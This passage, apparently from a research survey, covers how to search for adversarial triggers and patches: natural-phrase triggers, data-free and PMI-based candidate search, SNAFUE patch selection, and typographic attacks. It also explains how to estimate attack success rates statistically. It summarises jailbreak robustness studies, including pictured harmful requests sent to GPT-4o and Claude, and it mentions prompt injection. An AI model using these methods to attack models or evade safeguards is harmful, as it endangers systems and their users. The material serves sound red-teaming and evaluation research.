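| Negative | 8 | 20.07% | 8.55% | 2.85% |

Requiring natural phrasing lowers success by 6 to 24 points here, with the largest loss for three-word phrases on positive reviews. Most of this loss seems to come from limiting the search to phrases the generator can write. Among those phrases, fluency and strength hardly conflict. Across the 256 eight-word candidates for negative reviews, the correlation between the two was close to zero, and choosing the phrase on strength alone would have lowered accuracy by less than one more point.

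In return, the attacker gets a phrase that fewer people notice. Human raters judged 44% of the texts with a natural phrase to be naturally written, compared with 23% of those with an unrestricted phrase and 83% of unmodified texts. Raters still called the texts with natural phrases unnatural half the time. One of the winning phrases was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", which looks grammatical at a glance but makes little sense.

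Fluent phrases also carry meaning, so adding one can change the correct answer, which makes them harder to defend as artifacts than meaningless strings. For SNLI, the method returned "a man stabbed his son" as a phrase to put before the second sentence. The first sentence almost never implies that anyone stabbed his son, so a model that stops answering "entailment" is arguably correct.

A simpler way to make phrases less conspicuous is to exclude fragments of words from the search. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (Xu, Broda et al., 2022) did this when attacking a classifier that flags unfair clauses in online terms of service, because the strongest phrases contained fragments that look like typing errors in a contract. The phrases without fragments were slightly weaker, but the 19 people in a test took longer to find them and missed more of them.

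### Finding phrases without any data

The searches above all need real inputs to test phrases on. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) replaced these inputs with text they extracted from the model itself. They started with a row of "the"s and used gradients to swap in words until the model was as confident as possible in one class. For positive reviews, this produced strings such as "energizes captivated" and "artistry passion". They then ran the usual gradient search with these strings in place of real reviews.

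The phrases found without data were about as strong as those found with real data. On positive reviews, both lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 9.6%. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 8.1% without data and to 7.9% with it. The film-review results need some caution because the phrase for positive reviews was "useless endurance useless", even though sentiment words had been removed. The SNLI results are better evidence because the strings extracted from that model were gibberish to a human reader, yet the search still found "nobody", the same word found with real data.

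An attacker who has the model therefore doesn't need its training data, at least for these small classifiers. The match between the two versions also suggests that the strongest phrases work almost regardless of the surrounding text. How success grows with the number of real examples is a separate question, and the answer may differ for phrases that interact more with the surrounding text.

### Word counts as a source of candidates

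Singla and colleagues looked at why the method works and found that the extracted words tend to be closely tied to one label in the training data. The usual measure of this is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Here $p(w, c)$ is the share of the data in which word $w$ appears with label $c$, and $p(w)$ and $p(c)$ are their separate shares. The score is zero if the word and the label are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than they would if unrelated. Suppose SNLI's three labels are equally common and 80 of the 100 sentences containing some word carry the label "contradiction". The word's PMI with "contradiction" is then $\log(0.8 / 0.333) \approx 0.88$.

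Rare words can distort the ranking. A word that appears three times, always with "contradiction", has a PMI of 1.10 and would rank above the first word despite very little evidence. To correct for this, Wallace and colleagues added 100 to the count for every word-label pair, which lowers the first word's score to 0.30 and the rare word's to 0.02.

With this correction, 23 of the 30 SNLI trigger words they list rank in the top 5% for their target label, and "nobody" ranks first for "contradiction". Five of the seven exceptions are words meant to produce "entailment", the hardest label to force. The words that Singla and colleagues extracted from their models were less closely associated with the labels, with averages between the 68th and 82nd percentiles.

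Words with high PMI for a class can also mislead a model without any search. Wallace and colleagues tried words with very high PMI for "contradiction". In one model, "no" lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.46% to 2.26%, "naked" to 3.77%, and "tv" to 1.45%. The word "tv" has no negative meaning, but it appears often in the contradictory sentences that people wrote for the dataset.

Label counts work less well on other tasks. For the contract classifier, Xu and colleagues built a phrase from the eight words most closely tied to "fair", using a version of PMI that gives more weight to common words. The phrase lowered accuracy on unfair clauses from 80% to about 60%, compared with about 76% for plain PMI and 16.9% for their gradient search. On film reviews, Arockiaraj and colleagues lowered accuracy to 38% using the three most frequent words in negative reviews, and to 8.6% using gradient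 search. Counting single words also doesn't capture word order, so it could not have produced the suffixes that worked on Jev.

Even so, computing the counts requires no queries, and anyone with the training data or something similar can do it. A searcher could then test only the 200 words most closely tied to the target label, on ten inputs each. That takes 2,000 queries instead of 300,000 for the whole vocabulary. Comparing embeddings can shorten a list of logos to test in the same way.

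## Ranking candidates without testing each one

A *proxy* is an easily computed quantity that predicts an artifact's success rate without measuring it. Examples include word counts and the gradient estimate that Wallace and colleagues used to pick replacement words. For pictures, the usual proxy is similarity between embeddings. The searcher runs each candidate through the network once, by itself, and compares its embedding with that of something known to push the network towards the target class. The searcher then tests only the closest matches on real inputs.

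### How SNAFUE chooses patches

Casper and colleagues built their search for copy/paste attacks on this idea. They call it SNAFUE, for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. Each attack has a source class and a target class, such as making envelopes look like cartons to ResNet18, a small image classifier trained on ImageNet. The search has four steps:

1. Train 30 synthetic patches with an image generator, using gradients to adjust each patch until pasting it anywhere on an envelope tends to produce "carton". Keep the 10 strongest.
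2. Run these 10 patches and 265,457 natural images through the classifier, and record the activations in the layer just before the class scores. These are the embeddings.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between every natural image and every synthetic patch. Discard natural images for which the classifier already ranks "carton" among its top ten classes, then keep the 300 that are most similar to any synthetic patch.
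4. Paste each of the 300 at random positions on 50 photographs of envelopes, and keep the 10 that raise the classifier's confidence in "carton" the most.

Synthetic patches are often hard for people to describe, so they reveal little about what the classifier has learned. SNAFUE uses them to find natural images with a similar effect, such as pictures of cats. Before comparing embeddings, it gives less weight to features that vary more across the synthetic patches and more weight to the patches that worked best.

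This may work because ResNet18 averages its features over the whole picture and computes the class scores from that average. The pasted patch covers about 15% of the picture, so it supplies roughly 15% of the average, and two patches with similar embeddings should shift the scores in similar directions. The argument is only approximate, because the network also responds to the patch's edges and to how the patch combines with its surroundings.

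### What the filter saves

Testing all 265,457 images on 50 photographs would take 13.3 million queries per attack. SNAFUE needs 15,000 queries to test the 300 remaining images, plus 265,457 runs to embed the full set once. Every later attack can reuse those embeddings. Making the synthetic patches takes much more computation than testing the remaining images. Each patch takes 64 batches of 32 insertions, so 30 patches take 61,440 insertions. Each insertion also needs a gradient, which makes it about three times as much work as a plain run, so the total is equivalent to about 184,000 runs.

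The number of synthetic patches could be much smaller. When Casper and colleagues varied it on 100 pairs of classes, using anywhere from 4 to 64 patches led to natural patches of about the same strength. They attribute this to the synthetic patches resembling each other. Using fewer patches means the search takes less computation, but the resemblance also means that ten patches may all reflect the same weakness and miss others.

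The table compares the computation required for one attack and for the 5,000 attacks in the main experiment, which paired each of 1,000 source classes with five targets. It excludes the embedding pass and image generation.

| Method | One attack | 5,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every image | 13.3 million runs | 13.3 billion runs |
| SNAFUE, 30 synthetic patches | 199,000 runs | 1.0 billion runs |
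| SNAFUE, 4 synthetic patches | 40,000 runs | 0.2 billion runs |

For a single attack, SNAFUE with 30 synthetic patches takes 67 times less compute than an exhaustive search, but over the whole experiment it takes only 13 times less. The difference shrinks because an exhaustive search can reuse its queries across targets, whereas SNAFUE has to train new synthetic patches for each one. SNAFUE also requires white-box access, while an exhaustive search needs only labels.

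### What SNAFUE found

The 5,000 attacks used pairs of classes that the classifier already tends to confuse. Of the 50,000 natural patches selected, 3,451 (6.9%) succeeded on at least half of the source photographs. The best patch from each attack succeeded that often in 963 of the 5,000 attacks (about 19%). Both rates are probably a little high, because the same 50 photographs seem to have been used to choose the patches and to score them.

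As a control, Casper and colleagues cut patches from the centre of target-class images and screened them in the same proportion. Of these, 10.4% reached the 50% mark. This control is hard to match because a patch cut from a photograph of a carton, for example, usually shows a carton. SNAFUE's patches reached the mark two-thirds as often, even though the filter had removed images that the classifier associates with the target.

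But the control doesn't show how much the embeddings contributed. To measure that, one would test 300 random natural images on the same photographs and keep the best 10. The selected patches got stronger as more natural images were put through the final test, so some of SNAFUE's success must come from that test rather than the proxy. If similarity had ranked the images perfectly, the best 10 would already have been at the top of the list, and testing more would not have helped.

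Attacks using natural patches mostly failed between unrelated classes. Casper and colleagues paired ten kinds of clothing with ten traffic-related targets, such as "street sign", and only one of the 1,000 selected patches succeeded on at least half of the photographs. Synthetic patches usually met that threshold, so the classifier can be fooled between these classes. Either the pool contained hardly any natural images that would work, or the filter missed the ones that would.

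No one has tested every image, for these classes or any others, so we don't know how many good patches the filter discards. Such a test would be feasible for the clothing experiment. Its 100 attacks share ten source classes, so testing every image would take 133 million queries, or about 37 hours at 1,000 queries a second.

The rule that discards target-like images may also remove good artifacts. It is meant to catch pictures that show the target, but it discards any picture that the classifier mistakes for the target, even if a person would see no resemblance. For example, if a classifier labeled a basketball logo on its own as "Boeing", the rule would discard the logo, although Qraitem and colleagues were looking for exactly this kind of artifact. The rule also misses some pictures it is meant to catch, such as pictures of African elephants when the target was "Indian elephant".

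### Embedding similarity and measured success

SNAFUE compares pictures with each other. Other researchers have asked whether similarity between a text and a picture predicts how well the text works as an artifact.

Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) ran the most direct test in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*. They wrote each of 579 words on 30,940 photographs and ran all the combinations, about 17.9 million, through an open-source version of CLIP. Words changed the label more often when their embeddings were more similar to the photograph's. This held for weak, moderate and strong words. However, the researchers counted any wrong label as a success, not just the one written on the photograph.

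Wang and colleagues then gave each of 579 photographs a different word. Choosing the most similar word still available raised the success rate by 21% over choosing at random. It also beat choosing by each word's measured strength, but that strategy could help little because every word had to be used exactly once. A search for a universal artifact has no such restriction, so the strongest word can go on every picture. When the researchers allowed up to ten repeats, choosing by measured strength improved faster, although choosing by similarity still did better.

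So similarity is useful for matching words to pictures. Finding one artifact that pushes all pictures towards "senior" requires a different comparison, perhaps between each artifact and the caption "a photo of a senior". This would take very little compute for the 87,000 web graphics. Qraitem and colleagues had already computed CLIP embeddings to pick them out of the web collection, so an attacker targeting the same CLIP model could rank them without running the image encoder again. But the ranking would favour graphics that depict older people, and a similar ranking for "greedy" would probably put an Adidas logo far from the top. SNAFUE's synthetic patches have an advantage here because they show what changes the classifier's output, whether or not it resembles the target.

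Much higher correlations come from Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*. They turned 1,000 harmful requests into pictures of text and asked four models to follow the instructions in the picture: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B. For a request $p$ and its picture $I$, with both embeddings scaled to length one, they measured the distance

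$$d(p, I) = \lVert z_I - z_p \rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2\,(z_I \cdot z_p)}$$

so a small distance means a high cosine similarity. With embeddings from a model called JinaCLIP, the correlation between distance and success rate was −0.71 to −0.80, depending on the model under attack. With Qwen3-VL-Embedding it was −0.81 to −0.93.

Each of these correlations rests on just 12 points, one per font size, and each point averages over the same 1,000 requests, so the correlations show which font sizes work but not which requests do. Even the font-size result depends heavily on the smallest print, because at 6 pixels the models can barely read the text, which makes the distance large and the success rate low. Among the ten sizes from 10 pixels up, the published averages give correlations between −0.59 and +0.80, with the wrong sign for both GPT-4o and Claude. Differences in success rate between kinds of request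 don't follow the distance either. At a fixed font size, the group of requests with the smallest average distance never succeeded against GPT-4o, while a group with a larger distance succeeded 38.4% of the time.

### Proxies that rank models

Some of the strongest results for proxies come from a different problem, in which the attacks stay fixed and the models vary. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) measured how easily 33 language models could be made to comply with harmful requests. Their full test tries 727 different prompts for each of 300 requests and counts a success if any of them works. This takes 1,731 seconds per request on a fast graphics processor, compared with about a second to send the plain request once.

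The proxy test ranked the models almost as the full test did, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across model families. The highest linear correlation, 0.87, probably came from another proxy, which alters the input's embeddings directly and takes about five seconds per request. Plain requests give a poor linear fit because they succeed less than 5% of the time on all but the weakest models. They can still rank the models correctly if there are at least 50 requests. With fewer, many of the more robust models score exactly zero and can't be told apart.

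In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) predicted that a new model would be about as vulnerable as fully tested models that gave similar answers. They combined this prediction with the new model's own results on 50 prompts, instead of 2,622, and identified the most vulnerable quarter of 79 models with a score of 0.94. Guessing would score about 0.25, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

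These results would help someone decide which of several classifiers deserves a full artifact search. They aren't evidence that a proxy can pick the best of 87,000 logos for one classifier. Ranking models is easier because each model's score averages over hundreds of requests and models differ enormously in robustness. Beyer and colleagues' quick test also doesn't show which of the 727 prompts works best.

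Ranking attacks by how many other models they fool is a closer parallel to ranking artifacts. In *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) tested altered inputs on several private stand-in models before using any on the real target. Choosing the top-ranked inputs raised the success rate from about 20% with random choice to nearly the best possible. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) had called it practically impossible to predict whether a specific altered input would fool another model. In that paper's experiment, two stand-ins that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on just 14% of the targeted attacks that fooled at least one target.

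The two findings are compatible because picking a few good attacks out of many requires less accuracy than predicting the outcome of each one. Using several stand-ins also averages out some of their quirks. However, both papers studied alterations that were each made for a single input, so the figures may not apply to logos.

### Checking a proxy before relying on it

A searcher can check a proxy by measuring the real success rate of some candidates and comparing the two rankings. The usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between candidate $i$'s two ranks, and there are $m$ candidates without ties, then

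$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

It equals 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A search has more use for *recall*, the share of the truly best candidates that survive the filter. If $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ best candidates and $S_K$ the set of $K$ that the proxy keeps, recall is

$$R = \frac{|S_K \cap T_k|}{k}$$

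The two can disagree badly. Suppose that a proxy ranks ten logos as follows:

| Logo | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by measured success | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rank by proxy | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Four logos are each two places off, so the squared differences add up to 16 and $\rho = 1 - 96/990 = 0.90$. Yet a searcher who keeps the proxy's top two gets C and D and loses both of the best logos. The problem gets worse with larger pools. If a proxy swaps the best ten of 100 logos with the next ten and ranks the rest perfectly, the correlation is 0.99 but the recall of the top ten is still zero. Most of the correlation comes from ordering mediocre and useless candidates, which the searcher doesn't care about. Keeping a longer list helps, because the proxy's top four in the small example and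 top 20 in the larger one include all the best logos.

A proxy that ranks candidates well overall can still miss the best ones. *ZAPS* (Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun, 2026) studied proxies for choosing a neural network design without training each candidate, using 15,625 designs whose accuracy after training is known. The proxy with the highest rank correlation, 0.775, placed none of the 100 best designs in its top 200, while a random selection of 200 would include about one on average. Another proxy, with a correlation of about 0.7, placed 22 of them in its top 200.

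Researchers in that field therefore often evaluate the top-ranked designs separately. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (2022) suggests that precision among these designs may be more useful than Spearman's correlation, and *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023) also computes the correlation within the best 5%. The correlation among the four best logos in the table is −0.6.

Measuring recall for artifacts is harder because their true success rates are unknown. With a loose filter, testing a random subsample is enough. One could test 2,000 of the 265,457 natural images on 50 photographs each, using 100,000 queries, and count how many of the 20 most successful fall in the proxy's top 5%. SNAFUE's filter is far stricter. It keeps about one image in 900, which would leave only about two of the 2,000, too few to estimate recall well.

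Another option is to test a random sample of the images the filter rejected. Suppose that 30 of the 300 survivors and 2 of 1,000 rejected images succeed on at least half of the photographs. The survivors are then 50 times as likely to work. But the filter rejected 265,157 images, of which about 530 would work at that rate, so its recall is only about 5%. This estimate is rough because it depends on two successes. Even if none of the 1,000 worked, there could still be several hundred working images among those rejected.

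Low recall is a serious problem for a developer who wants to list a classifier's weaknesses or show that it has none of a certain kind, though it matters little to an attacker who needs only one good artifact. The developer can best check a strict filter by testing every candidate for one or two attacks, which takes 13.3 million queries per attack with SNAFUE's pool.

Researchers can also test a search by planting a weakness in a classifier and checking whether the search finds it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to respond to 12 triggers, such as a smiley that makes it answer "bullfrog". They showed the output of SNAFUE and eight other methods to groups of 100 people and asked them to pick the real trigger from eight options. SNAFUE was among the best methods, but none led people to the right answer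 more than half the time. These results depend on how recognisable each method's output is as well as on how good its search is. Planted triggers may also be easier to find than natural ones because networks learn them strongly.

Measured success rates can also improve the proxy. Touayouch and colleagues, who limited themselves to training 200 designs, began with 50, half from the region the proxies ranked highest and half spread over the whole collection. They fitted a model to predict accuracy from the proxies and the layout of the design, used it to choose the next batch, and refitted it with the new results. This method found 52 of the best 100 designs on average, compared with 22 for the best proxy alone. A searcher could do the same with logos by measuring the success rates of a few thousand, fitting a model to predict success from their embeddings, and testing the most promising of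 the rest.

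## What a few samples reveal about one artifact

Checking a proxy requires measured success rates, and most of the searches above measure them on few inputs. Qraitem and colleagues used ten images per class, the attack on Jev used ten documents, and Casper and colleagues used 50 photographs. The error in such a rate is easiest to work out for a single artifact that someone chose before seeing any results. (An artifact that came first among thousands was probably also lucky, so its score needs a further correction.)

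Suppose the artifact is a logo meant to make a classifier label a face "smiling". The logo's true success rate $p$ is the share of all frowning faces on which it would work. Testing the logo on ten such faces gives an estimate, $\hat{p}$.

### How far off ten inputs can be

Give each tested face a value $Y$ of 1 if the logo succeeds and 0 if it fails. The mean of $Y$ is $p$. Since $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$, the mean of $Y^2$ is also $p$, which makes the variance of $Y$ equal to $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. For $n$ faces drawn independently the variances add up, and dividing the number of successes by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$:

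$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{n\,p(1-p)}{n^2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat{p}) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error (SE) is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. If the true rate is 50%, the SE is 16 percentage points with 10 faces and 5 points with 100. Halving the SE requires four times as many faces.

The usual textbook interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate $\hat{p}$, with the standard error calculated from $\hat{p}$ because $p$ is unknown. It works badly with so few samples. With eight successes out of ten, it runs from 55% to 105%. With ten out of ten, it runs from 100% to 100%, which would mean that ten faces were enough to determine $p$ exactly.

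The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids both problems. To compute it, one considers every possible true rate, works out the standard error that belongs to that rate, and keeps the rates that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the result. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents that uses this interval for attack success rates, defines its endpoints as the solutions of

$$(\hat{p} - p)^2 = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{n}$$

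where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. This is a quadratic equation in $p$, and solving it gives

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For eight successes out of ten, the interval is 49% to 94%. It extends further below 80% than above it because the standard error depends on the true rate, and is about 16 percentage points at 49% but only 7 at 94%. For 80 successes out of 100, the interval narrows to 71–87%.

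The choice of interval matters with samples this small. If a logo works on 90% of faces and we test it on ten, the textbook interval contains the true rate only 65% of the time, mainly because the logo often succeeds on all ten faces and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. The Wilson interval contains the true rate 93% of the time.

Recent comparisons of interval methods support using the Wilson interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. It advises against using the textbook interval for these tests, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the Wilson interval and the Bayesian Jeffreys interval scored best on simulated yes/no data, and both contained the true value about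 as often as they should on real data. The paper recommends Wilson for consistency with the other non-Bayesian methods it uses.

Failures are just as ambiguous as successes. If the logo fails on all ten faces, its true rate may still be as high as 26%, because a logo that works on 26% of faces fails ten times in a row with probability $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$. In general, $n$ failures and no successes give a one-sided 95% upper bound of

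$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

So ten faces can separate a logo that almost always works from one that almost never does. They can't separate 60% from 80%.

### What ten images per class amounts to

Qraitem and colleagues used ten images per class for all five of their tasks and describe this as sufficient to estimate the success rate. But each estimate uses only images from the opposing classes, so its precision depends on the number of classes. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals for a single artifact, and the one-sided bound if it succeeds on none of the images.

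| Task | Opposing images | Interval if half succeed | Interval if 80% succeed | Upper bound if none succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or gender (2 classes) | 10 | 24–76% | 49–94% | 26% |
| Age (4 classes) | 30 | 33–67% | 63–90% | 9.5% |
| Country (211 classes) | 2,100 | 48–52% | 78–82% | 0.14% |

For countries, ten per class is plenty. For smiling and gender it gives only a rough idea of how well any one artifact works.

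The evidence for the claim is a graph that plots the attacks' success rate, averaged over all models and datasets, against the number of images used to estimate the artifacts' effects. For every type of artifact, the success rate levels off quickly as the number of images grows. Since the study measures final success rates on a separate test set, the graph presumably shows how well the *chosen* artifacts perform, given how many images the search used to choose them.

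A curve like that can be flat even if the individual estimates are poor. Suppose a search tests two logos, with true success rates of 85% and 80%, on a separate set of ten images each and chooses the one that scores higher. It will choose the weaker logo about 39% of the time if ties are broken at random. That choice lowers the success rate by only five points, so the chosen logo works on 83.1% of new images on average. With 100 images per logo, the search chooses the weaker one about 18% of the time, and the average rises to 84.1%. The curve would rise by one point, although the standard error of each estimate has fallen by more than two-thirds.

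Averaging flattens the curve further. If chance shifts the result of a single search by five points either way, it shifts the average of 25 independent searches by only one point. The average also mixes tasks of very different sizes. If the horizontal axis counts images per class, the country task would already have 420 opposing images at two per country, so adding more would hardly improve its results.

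The graph therefore supports the narrower claim that a search with few images finds artifacts about as strong as those found with more, which is still useful to an attacker. It doesn't show that ten images give a reliable estimate of any particular artifact's success rate. A direct test would score the same artifacts on several different sets of ten images and measure how much each score changes. Another test would compare each artifact's ten-image score with its success rate on a large held-out set, separately for each task.

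### Three definitions of success

A success rate depends on what counts as a success as well as on the number of images, and the three main studies of image artifacts each define success differently.

In *SLANT*, Qraitem and colleagues use the raw rate, the share of images that the model assigns to the target class once the logo is added. Their formula averages over the whole dataset, including images that belong to the target class. This hardly matters when the target is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but in a balanced two-class task, a logo with no effect on a perfect classifier would score 50%.

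Casper and colleagues report a patch's effect as the raw rate minus the rate without the patch. The effect can be negative if the patch makes the model less likely to predict the target.

In the web-artifact study, Qraitem and colleagues rank candidates by the raw rate on opposing-class images but use a stricter measure for the final results. An artifact can change an answer simply by hiding something, as when a logo over the mouth makes a frown hard to see. To check for this, they mask the artifact's position and keep only the images that the model still classifies correctly. If $N$ images pass, $y_i$ is the true class of image $i$ and $x_i^{\text{mask}}$ is the masked image, then

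$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{masked}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[ f(x_i \oplus a) = c^* \;\text{ and }\; f(x_i^{\text{mask}}) = y_i \right]$$

This example uses 20 portraits of teenagers and a retirement graphic meant to produce the answer "senior". The table gives the model's answers in each condition.

| Number of portraits | Unaltered | Area masked | With the graphic |
|---|---|---|---|
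| 2 | senior | senior | senior |
| 4 | teen | adult | senior |
| 8 | teen | teen | senior |
| 6 | teen | teen | teen |

The raw rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Subtracting the two portraits that came out as "senior" anyway leaves an effect of 60 percentage points. Only the 14 portraits in the last two rows pass the masking check, and the graphic succeeds on eight of them, a masked rate of 57%.

The masked rate can also be the highest of the three. If the graphic had produced "adult" rather than "senior" for the four portraits in the second row, the raw rate would be 50% and the effect 40 points. The masked rate would still be 57%, because it excludes those portraits either way.

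Discarding those four portraits is questionable in the original example. With the area masked, the model answered "adult", not "senior", so hiding that part of the picture does not explain the "senior" answers the graphic produced. The check makes more sense in a two-class task, where any wrong answer on a masked image is the target class. With more classes, one could subtract the rate of "senior" answers on the masked images from the rate with the graphic. This gives a difference of 60 points here and uses all 20 portraits. Dropping six of the 20 also makes the result less precise, with a 95% interval of 33–79% for the masked rate compared with 48–85% for the raw rate.

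If every artifact in a search is tested on the same images, ranking by raw rate or by effect gives the same order, because the same number is subtracted from every score. The choice matters when comparing targets or models. For "cruel" in the *SLANT* experiments, the rate without a logo was already about 40%, so no logo could have an effect of more than about 60 points.

The masking check takes extra queries, but all artifacts of the same size and shape can share the results from one set of masked images. Ten images and nine positions therefore need only 90 extra queries. Using a fresh random position for every artifact and image would nearly double the number of queries in a search, so that version is better saved for the final measurement.

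Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because they can measure different quantities. The rates of up to 90% for web artifacts are masked rates, while the 50% threshold for SNAFUE's patches applies to the effect. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates have this problem, and that they often fail to support claims about which system is safer or which attack is stronger.

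Some newer work on language models does subtract a baseline. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that a language model will read. It also tests the model on the same documents without the hidden instructions, and subtracts the rate at which the unwanted behaviour occurs anyway.

### Getting more from the same images

A tester who can't afford more queries can still reduce the error by using the images better.

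**Artifacts are easier to compare when they are tested on the same images.** Some portraits are close to the boundary between two classes, and almost any artifact can change their label. If each artifact is tested on a different set of ten portraits, a weak one may look strong because its set contains portraits whose labels are easy to change. Casper and colleagues avoid this by testing all 300 remaining patches for an attack on the same 50 photographs. If placement is random, drawing one position per photograph and using it for every artifact also helps.

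To see how much this helps, consider two artifacts, A and B, tested on the same $n$ images. Let $b$ be the share of images on which only A succeeds and $c$ the share on which only B succeeds. The difference between their success rates is $b - c$. On each image the difference is 1, −1 or 0, so its mean square is $b + c$, and the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{b} - \hat{c}) = \frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}$$

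Images on which both artifacts succeed or both fail add nothing to $b + c$. Suppose that A succeeds on 70 of 100 images and B on 60, and that only A succeeds on 15 of them and only B on five. The standard error of the ten-point difference is 4.4 points. If A and B had been tested on separate sets of 100 images, it would be 6.7 points, and matching the paired test's precision would take about 237 images for each artifact.

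The same formula applies to an artifact's effect, with the unaltered image in place of B, but pairing often reduces the standard error less. In the retirement graphic example, 12 portraits change to "senior" and none change away from it, so the standard error is 11 points. It would be 12 with separate portraits for the two conditions. Pairing is still worthwhile because the unaltered images need only one run each.

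**Use new images rather than new positions.** Testing ten photographs at nine positions gives 90 results, but they are worth less than 90 results from different photographs. If $m$ is the number of positions per photograph and $r$ the correlation between results on the same photograph, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{nm}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\,r\bigr]$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 90 results provide only as much information as 18 independent ones. Testing 90 photographs at one random position each takes the same number of queries and gives a much better estimate of the average success rate.

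Intervals that account for such groups of related results can also be unreliable when there are few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that the usual correction for grouping also fails on small samples. *Cortex* points out that if every group gives the same result, the interval shrinks to a point, even though the true rate is still uncertain.

**Sample evenly across classes.** An artifact for "senior" may work on most adults and few children, so a random sample that happens to contain many adults will overstate its success rate. Taking equal numbers from each class removes this source of error. If $p_k$ is the success rate in class $k$, $K$ is the number of opposing classes and the tester draws $n/K$ images from each, then

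$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k (1 - p_k)$$

Suppose that an artifact works on 90% of adults, 50% of teenagers and 10% of children. With ten images from each group, the standard error of the average success rate is 6.9 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for 30 images drawn at random from all three groups. Random sampling would need about 52 images to be as precise. This average gives each group equal weight, so if most of the images the classifier will process are of adults, the tester should weight the group rates accordingly.

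**Measure confidence as well as labels.** As in the attack on Jev, probabilities can reveal an effect before any label changes. If $q_i$ is the probability of the target class for the unaltered image and $q_i^a$ the probability with the artifact, the average change and its standard error are

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (q_i^a - q_i), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\bar{d}) = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

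where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the individual changes. Suppose that a logo raises the probability of "senior" from about 5% to 15% on ten portraits, and the changes have a standard deviation of five points. The success rate is zero out of ten, which says almost nothing about whether the logo has any effect. But the average change of ten points is more than six times its standard error, so the logo clearly does something. Casper and colleagues choose their final patches by the gain in confidence. A yes/no score on 50 photographs can take only 51 values, so it would leave many of their 300 patches tied.

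Changes in confidence can also be misleading. In a two-class task, one logo might raise the probability of the target class from 1% to 45% on every image, which never changes the label. Another might raise it from 1% to 95% on 40% of the images and have no effect on the rest. The first logo has the larger average gain, 44 points compared with about 38, even though only the second changes any labels. Because probabilities can't exceed 100%, a logo that raises an image from 90% to 99% also shows only a small gain, even if it would have overcome much stronger evidence for the other class.

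Comparing confidence between models is riskier still. A CLIP-type model multiplies every similarity score by a learned constant. Doubling that constant moves most probabilities closer to 0 or 1 without changing any predicted label. A difference in average confidence gain between two models may therefore come from this constant rather than the artifact.

Working with the scores before the softmax is often better. The *margin* is the target class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and the artifact succeeds when the margin is above zero. A tester could compute the margins of 1,000 unaltered portraits once, then use ten portraits to estimate how far each artifact shifts the margin. If a logo raises it by about three units, its predicted success rate is the share of the 1,000 portraits with an original margin above −3. This uses information from all 1,000 portraits but needs only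 ten queries per logo. The prediction will be wrong if the shift varies a lot from portrait to portrait, so it's worth checking against real success rates for a few logos. Like any method based on scores, it can't be used by someone who sees only labels.

### Sample sizes in recent studies

Turning the formula for the standard error around gives the number of inputs needed for a chosen margin of error $e$:

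$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

The required sample size is largest at $p = 0.5$, so that value is the safe choice when the true rate is unknown. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, used this formula to test a language model that writes attacks on other language models. At 95% confidence, the formula gives 384 inputs for a margin of five points, 97 for ten points and 9,604 for one point. With ten inputs, the margin is 31 points.

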